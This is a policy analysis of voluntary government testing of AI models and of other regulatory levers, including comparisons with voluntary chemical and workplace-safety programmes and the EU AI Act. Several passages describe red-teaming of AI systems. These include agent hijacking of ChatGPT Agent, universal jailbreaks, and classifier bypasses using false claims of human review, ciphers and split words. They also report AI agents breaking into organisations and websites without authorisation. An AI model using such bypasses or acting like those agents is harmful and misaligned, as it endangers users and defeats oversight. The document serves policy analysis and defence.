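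Which developers a government should most want to recruit therefore depends on the type of risk. Each new participant helps prevent accidents roughly in proportion to how much people use its models. For deliberate misuse, however, a single capable model outside the programme may be enough for every determined attacker. Persuading nine out of ten developers of capable models to join could then achieve very little, and most of the benefit might come only when the last one joins.

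#### When the assumptions fail

The equation is too pessimistic as long as untested models are less capable than tested ones, because an attacker who switches to an untested model gets a worse tool. However, untested models lag behind the leading models by only months. The equation also leaves out what governments and defenders can do with the findings. If a test shows that new models can exploit a particular kind of software flaw, repairing the flaw protects against attacks from any model.

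The equation may also be too optimistic, because someone who moves from a closed model to downloaded weights escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans as well as its refusals. Suppose the use that moves carries 1.5 times its original risk, another invented figure. If 30% of the use moved, total risk would fall by 16% instead of 28%. If more than half moved, total risk would be higher than without testing.

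Nobody seems to have published measurements of c, r or d for government testing of AI. The displacement share would be especially hard to measure because nobody can observe how people use downloaded models. The equation is therefore better for comparing kinds of risk than for estimating how much testing has reduced any of them.

### What a controller learns from volunteers

In the account of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, controllers act on their picture of a process they can't observe completely. A testing institute does the same, and voluntary testing is likely to distort its picture. Similarly, an operator in charge of a row of chemical tanks, with gauges only on the tanks whose owners had agreed to them, could read every gauge correctly and still misjudge the row as a whole.

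Suppose ten AI models are equally popular and an institute tests the six whose developers volunteered them. A common jailbreak works in 10% of attempts on those six and in 60% of attempts on the other four. The average across all ten is 30%, but the institute would estimate 10% if it treated its six as typical. Running more tests on the six would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 30%. These numbers are invented too, but CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation found a much larger gap between the models of two participating developers and those of one that did not participate.

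When testing is voluntary, an institute may overestimate what a typical model can do, because participants include the developers of some of the most capable models. If participants also spend more on safeguards than other developers do, the institute will underestimate how easily people can misuse a typical model. An institute that corrected only for differences in capability would then become even more complacent about misuse.

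#### Gaps in what participants reveal

Participants also choose what to reveal about themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that this selective disclosure biases the evidence available to policymakers. It gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes became deceptive or aggressive towards users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on the incident. The *International AI Safety Report* found that policymakers know little about how developers build, protect and evaluate most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

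Unlike the operator of the tanks, a testing institute may also stop receiving information if it acts on what it learns. Rost notes that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. If an institute publishes an embarrassing result or helps another agency restrict a model, the developer may not submit the next one. An institute that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be lenient with participants, even when its tests show something alarming.

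#### How a wrong picture leads to wrong actions

Leveson distinguishes four ways in which a controller can make a process unsafe. It can fail to act, take a harmful action, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. Each could happen to an institute that relies on volunteers:

- It fails to warn anyone about a dangerous model because it has never tested it.
- It presses participants for stricter safeguards without noticing that attackers are moving to models with weaker ones.
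- It finds a serious fault in an open-weight model only after thousands of people have downloaded it.
- It stops following a model after one assessment, while users go on improving their copies.

Post-release evaluation helps with some of these errors. It can reveal that an institute has overlooked a dangerous model, and repeated evaluation can show how a model's abilities grow as people build better tools around it. But it comes too late to fix an open-weight model before people copy it. The table shows which parts of the institute's understanding of the models it can correct.

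| Error in the institute's picture | Can post-release evaluation correct it? |
|---|---|
| Treating participants' models as typical | Yes, if the institute runs the same tests on other developers' models |
| Relying on a developer's own scores | Largely, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro |
| Underestimating an untested open-weight model | Largely, if testers also remove its refusals |
| Underestimating an untested closed model | Partly, because filters may hide what it can do |
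| Missing hidden behaviour or problems in the training data | Rarely, even with the weights |
| Not knowing about unreleased or internal models | No |

The institute also has to choose the right models to evaluate. When CAISI compared DeepSeek with American developers, it left out those that had no agreement with it. CAISI can test released models from Meta or Amazon on the same questions without an agreement, but its published evaluations since then have focused on Chinese developers.

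## Evidence from voluntary programmes in other industries

American companies have been joining voluntary safety and environmental programmes since the 1980s, and economists have compared those that joined with those that stayed out. In the chemical industry, heavier polluters were more likely to join, and joining did not make them clean up faster, although it may have prevented accidents. Researchers still disagree about whether a government programme on toxic releases worked, and there is much less evidence on a workplace safety programme.

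### What companies signed up to

The main trade association of the US chemical industry, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and during the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but set no targets, and companies assessed their own progress each year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes a board member of the association who called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

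The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its 33/50 programme until 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of toxic chemicals by 33% from 1988 levels by 1992, and by 50% by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Joining was not supposed to affect how the EPA enforced the law. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) contrast this with Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which companies certified as "clean" can delay inspections and possible fines.

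The Voluntary Protection Programs work differently because a worksite has to qualify. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set them up in 1982 to recognise worksites with exemplary safety programmes, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. EHS Today reported that the programs covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers by 2009.

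Researchers studying the two pollution programmes had unusually good data on both the companies that joined and those that stayed out. Since 1987, factories that handle more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they belong to any programme.

### Who joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. Companies whose plants released more than this estimate were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry.

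Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mainly made chemicals also joined more often. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Heavy polluters had another reason to join, since membership made them look like everyone else and could help them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice. Because Responsible Care didn't require companies to prove that they were clean, it didn't fit the simplest disclosure theory, which predicts that the cleanest companies will come forward first.

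Two things weaken this finding. Members may have reported their releases more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Many had also joined the trade association for its lobbying and other services before Responsible Care existed, and accepted the programme later as a new condition of membership. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after the programme began or that clean ones left.

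Larger companies were also more likely to join 33/50, according to Innes and Sam (2008). Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies had strong incentives to join because they could gain public recognition and might avoid liabilities and the costs of compulsory regulation. The Voluntary Protection Programs were meant to keep out the most dangerous worksites, so a low injury rate among their members would be weak evidence that membership improved safety.

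### Whether joining reduced pollution

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly each year than non-members, after allowing for differences such as size, branch of industry and initial pollution. But companies that found it hard to reduce pollution may have been the ones that joined, in which case the programme wasn't to blame. They therefore also compared each company with its own record over time, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect.

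The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, the programme did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

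*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with self-selection in another way, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company usually joins with all its plants, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana would then join too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. Cases like this help to separate the effect of membership from a plant's own reasons for polluting more or less.

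They found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants, about as much as the average plant cut in four years. The size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier version used 2,735 plants and a somewhat different measure, pollution per employee, and its main estimate ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns at one plant to clean up another. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

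The industry seems to have protected its reputation somewhat anyway. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore benefit from the programme without polluting less, although outsiders may have had better reason to be confident about accidents.

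The evidence on 33/50 is more favourable but disputed. Khanna and Damon corrected for the kind of company that joined and found that the programme led to significant reductions in releases. According to Innes and Sam, Vidovic and Khanna later argued, in 2007, that the effect vanished once they allowed for changes over time. Toxic releases were falling across American industry in those years, and a study that doesn't separate this decline from the effect of joining can overstate the programme's effect by including cuts that companies would have made anyway.

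*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) again found that participants cut their releases faster than non-participants. The effect was weaker when Bi and Khanna measured participation by company instead of by plant. One possible reason is that companies enrolled the plants where they already expected to make cuts. AI developers can be similarly selective because they choose which models to submit for testing.

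### Whether joining prevented accidents

The evidence on accidents is much more favourable to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years as in their pollution paper. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

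Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because they bear much of the cost themselves. An explosion can destroy equipment and stop production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, this is another reason to expect voluntary AI testing to do more against accidents than against misuse.

There is less evidence on the Voluntary Protection Programs. In a 2004 report, GAO wrote that employers and employees at nine worksites reported fewer injuries and illnesses, according to EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from joining without comparing these worksites with similar ones outside the programme. GAO's 2009 report looked at how OSHA ran the programme and did not estimate the effect of membership either. It recommended that OSHA develop goals and performance measures, which the programme still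 lacked after 27 years.

### Audits, penalties and the threat of regulation

For most of its first 15 years, Responsible Care put little pressure on members that did badly. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado of a paper they later published. Part of the reason was that competition law often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

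In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass their audits. Researchers could then compare the change at member plants with the change at other plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

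This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and working towards them, but set no limit on how much it could release. By 2002 the law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for auditors to enforce. Certification has done better elsewhere. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut emissions more than others, though another study found a slight effect in the wrong direction.

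The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors who check companies' own controls. These auditors could run into the same problem if they confirm that a developer has a process for finding dangerous capabilities but don't test what its models can do. CAISI and UK AISI test the models directly, which is closer to measuring a factory's emissions.

Government checks can also be lax, and an admission test is of limited use if members keep the government's endorsement after they stop meeting the standard. GAO examined OSHA's files on 30 worksites in the Voluntary Protection Programs where people had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The files contained no record of follow-up by the programme's regional staff. Inspectors had found violations related to the deaths at some sites, including seven serious ones at one site. Even so, some sites that no longer met the definition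 of an exemplary worksite stayed in the programme. Two months after GAO's report, OSHA's acting head issued *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), which ordered changes.

The best case for a credible penalty comes from nuclear power, where companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which could then inspect the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

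According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that impartial checks also help. The nuclear case supports his conclusion, but it has no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few companies, almost all of them usually join a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The effect of a threat of regulation is hard to measure even in larger industries, because a company that expects a new law to apply to everyone has a reason to improve whether or not it has joined a programme. Comparing members with non-members may therefore show no difference even when the threat is effective.

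### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Only about ten Western companies develop models that the US or British government might want to test early, and five of them have announced agreements with CAISI. With so few companies, no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of an agreement from other differences between companies such as OpenAI and Amazon. Nuclear power is a closer match because it also had few companies. But American nuclear operators faced little competition, while AI developers compete fiercely. The nuclear operators also already had a regulator that could shut them down, a power that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has over AI developers.

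Partial participation also works better against pollution than against misuse. If a third of chemical plants pollute less, people living near them benefit even if the other plants change nothing, whereas a determined attacker can switch to an untested AI model.

AI has nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory either. The public learns about many incidents only when a developer discloses them, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it reported that its models had broken into three organisations. A company that investigates itself thoroughly can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't. King and Lenox faced the same problem, because some companies may have reported their pollution more fully than others. Their data covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's production, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

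Routine pollution also happens every year, so researchers can see whether it is falling. The AI disasters that governments most want to prevent are rare or have never happened. King and Lenox considered chemical accidents too rare to measure a single company's performance well, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed data from thousands of plants to study such accidents. With ten developers, several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that testing had prevented one. Researchers could instead run the same jailbreaking and hijacking tests on models from participating and non-participating developers, and repeat them after a developer joins. This would show whether safeguards had improved, but not how much harm the improvement had prevented.

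## What test results have changed, and what governments can do about absent developers

Government tests have led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix flaws in their systems. In summer 2026 the US government also delayed one OpenAI model and took two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks. Both companies cooperate with government testers, and developers that don't are harder to influence. Governments can warn users, refuse to buy from these developers, press hosting companies and restrict trade, but none of this can retrieve published weights, and little of it gives a developer a reason to take part in testing. The European Union can demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose model there, but it has only been able to enforce this since August 2026.

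### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The two companies published the most detailed accounts, both on 12 September 2025. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a browser and other software on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found. They looked harmless at first because other protections in the product kept an attacker from using them. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

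CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked, but it found the flaws by attacking the released version, so OpenAI probably fixed them after launch. A tester without an agreement could have paid for the product and looked for the same flaws, though with less idea of where to look.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI depended much more on cooperation. From May 2025 the institute attacked the company's protections against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the account bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker. The institute searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and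 the institute tried again. The two met about once a week. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked, corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the smaller models that filter requests and answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both institutes tested the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they found weaknesses before and after release. Testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text. Other attacks used ciphers or split harmful words into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of only blocking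 that attack.

Both companies gain from presenting themselves as responsible, and neither published success rates from before and after the fixes. But the institutes backed their accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) referred readers to both posts. The closest thing to a measurement is UK AISI's opinion, as OpenAI reports it, that by the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques. An attacker would also have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

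Most of these repairs were to filters, monitoring and product design, so they would help much less with a developer like Z.ai, whose models run without such protections once downloaded. Expert help with safeguards is probably the best thing an institute can offer developers in return for early access, but it is least useful to those that cannot withdraw their models after release.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

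Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government ordered the company to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement that the blogger Willison (2026) quoted the next day.

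A report by Amazon researchers, rather than a government test, seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of the report. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the same explanation and discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board. It is unclear whether CAISI had tested Fable 5 before 9 June. If it had, either its staff missed this method or nobody considered it serious enough to delay the release.

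Testing played a larger part in ending the restriction. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. In Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

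The suspension probably kept little from attackers. When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its results are right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it that day from Moonshot, a Chinese developer with no announced CAISI agreement. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

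Governments and developers have no common standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone acts, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method.

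By June 2026 Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it still received an order that took effect immediately. Afterwards it promised more cooperation, including expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests. Another American developer would be no safer outside the programme, because the government can act on a report from anyone, though it might still conclude from Anthropic's case that cooperation earns little goodwill.

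### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

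CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This is the best-documented case of a government delaying a frontier model and testing it in the meantime. It is weaker evidence that test results caused the delay, because the White House made its request before CAISI's additional tests, although OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do. It is also unclear which of Altman's changes came from the tests and which from negotiation.

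The administration denied that it had approved anything. An official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That is correct under Executive Order 14409, which keeps the process voluntary. But the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market less than two weeks before making its request to OpenAI, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

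Developers themselves chose the delays announced in autumn 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause general releases of new advanced models and delay early training of the next one until January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says he described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

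### Incidents at participating companies

Taking part in government testing does not prove that a developer has its systems under control. The two developers with the longest record of testing also had the most serious publicly known incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. OpenAI later found that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

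These incidents also show a gap in the agreements. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches happened during the companies' own evaluations, but government testers mostly examine what customers could do with a model after release. A test in the last week before launch comes too late to prevent an accident inside the company. The public record can't show whether participating developers are more or less accident-prone than absent ones, because it depends largely on what developers disclose.

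### Warnings and device bans

Post-release test results can serve as a public warning. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation had little visible effect outside Washington, where a congressman cited it in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices. A warning may persuade a careful business to choose another model or add its own filters, but it doesn't change the copies people already have.

Warnings could encourage developers to join if participants saw the results first and could fix the faults before publication. But after the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare American dominance, a Chinese company that volunteered an early model would have been supplying material for another such announcement. Developers can also get good publicity from CAISI without an agreement, as Z.ai did when GLM-5.2 resisted all the standard hijacking attacks.

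Several governments went further than warnings. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, a few days after Texas banned them from state devices. These bans are a sensible precaution because they keep officials from sending documents to servers in China, but they didn't noticeably slow the spread of the models. CAISI found that downloads rose steeply that year.

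South Korea obtained more from DeepSeek by restricting public access to its app. The country's privacy regulator had new downloads of the chatbot suspended in February 2025, and the app returned to Korean stores in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The company evidently valued the Korean market enough to make that change. But the regulator asked for a fairly easy change to how DeepSeek handled personal data, not for an unreleased model, and Koreans could still download the model weights throughout the suspension.

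### Government purchasing

A government could also buy AI only from developers that let it test their models. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, so test results could influence what agencies buy. But the agreement doesn't require developers to allow testing. Before that agreement, in September 2025, the GSA announced arrangements that gave agencies access to Meta's Llama models and xAI's Grok, although CAISI had no announced agreement with either company at the time.

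The Pentagon has used its purchasing power against Anthropic, a developer that does take part in testing. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's guardrails, which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Other developers can see that the government bought from companies without testing agreements and excluded one that had cooperated since 2024. To get more developers to join, the government would have to make testing a stated condition of sale and apply it consistently.

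Such a condition would probably work on Meta or Amazon, which want federal customers. It would hardly affect DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which have little prospect of selling to the US government whatever they agree to. It also wouldn't stop anyone outside government from using those two companies' weights.

### Cloud and hosting companies

Most businesses rent access to large open-weight models from a cloud company instead of running them on their own hardware. The cloud company can filter a model's inputs and outputs or decline to offer it. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud catalogue in January 2025, within days of the model's release. If governments persuaded cloud companies to test models before offering them, that could protect many customers of developers that will never sign an agreement. Cloud companies have the skills to do this. Amazon sells access to Fable 5, and its own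 researchers got past that model's safeguards.

Removing a model from a download site achieves less. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a very offensive internet message board. Hugging Face acted within days, in response to critics rather than a government, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere. GPT-4chan was crude and had little practical use. A model that could write working cyberattacks would attract far more people willing to keep copies online.

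Pressure on hosts also has an uncertain effect on developers. If cloud companies offered only models that an institute had tested, a developer like Moonshot would reach fewer users abroad if it declined testing. It might accept testing, perhaps by a private firm or UK AISI rather than CAISI. But it could also turn to hosts in other countries, where the US and UK governments have little influence.

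### Export controls

The Fable 5 order worked quickly because Anthropic controls its models and is subject to American law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The government can't use the same power to withdraw a model that a Chinese company has published. Its controls on China instead limit the chips and other technology that developers need for training.

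Z.ai is a good test of this approach. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, so American firms need a licence to supply it. Nineteen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had tested. The restrictions may still have slowed the company, since it has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. But the restrictions give Z.ai no reason to cooperate with testers, because nothing it could show CAISI would get it off the list. The US government could offer to ease some of them in exchange for early testing. That incentive would be strong but risky, because more chips would help Z.ai build more capable models.

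Beijing is better placed to keep Chinese model weights from spreading because it can stop developers from publishing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would reduce the risk from future open-weight models but also make it harder for foreign institutes to test Chinese models.

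### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it has volunteered for testing. The main duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to correct problems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

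The Act requires developers to test their models themselves or commission the testing, and the Commission checks whether they have done it properly. Unlike a compulsory version of CAISI's programme, it does not require developers to hand models to the AI Office before release.

#### Open-weight models and the code of practice

The Act treats open-weight models differently depending on whether they pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The table follows the Commission guidance that the Arabic news site Arab48 summarised in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

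| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents and information for companies that build on the model | Exempt under certain conditions | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and misuse, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not required | Not required | Required |

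The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that total as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold. In July 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons published comments acknowledging that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing than the threshold assumes. The AI Office can also classify a model by its capabilities, so it could impose the full duties on an efficient Chinese model, but it would first have to make and defend that decision.

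Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Amazon and Cohere also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

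Amazon, Cohere and Mistral signed the code but have no announced agreements with CAISI, which runs voluntary testing for the US government. They probably signed because they had to comply with the Act anyway and the code gave them a clearer way to do so. But signing doesn't give a government tester early access to a model.

#### Requests to Chinese companies

The Commission has asked Chinese developers for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies.

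Accounts of the requests differ. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 companies got questions on copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the copyright group at more than 30. It also dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. More importantly, none of these accounts makes clear whether the Chinese companies were asked about dangerous capabilities or only about their training data.

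The Commission's requests still go beyond what CAISI or UK AISI can compel from any developer. The Commission can fine developers for incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers don't settle a question, it can evaluate the model itself. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had published no training summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Developers that want to avoid formal investigations therefore have some reason to talk to the office early. By October the Commission was reviewing replies, Arab48 reported, but it had announced no violations or penalties.

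#### Leaving the market

A developer can respond to European law by withdrawing instead of complying. When Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 in April 2025, its licence gave companies based in the EU no right to use the multimodal models. A Chinese developer may also deny that the law applies to it. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European legislation did not cover it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights stayed online. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. Law-abiding companies would then stop using it, but private copies would still work. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

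The AI Office may lack the staff to pursue many such cases. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.
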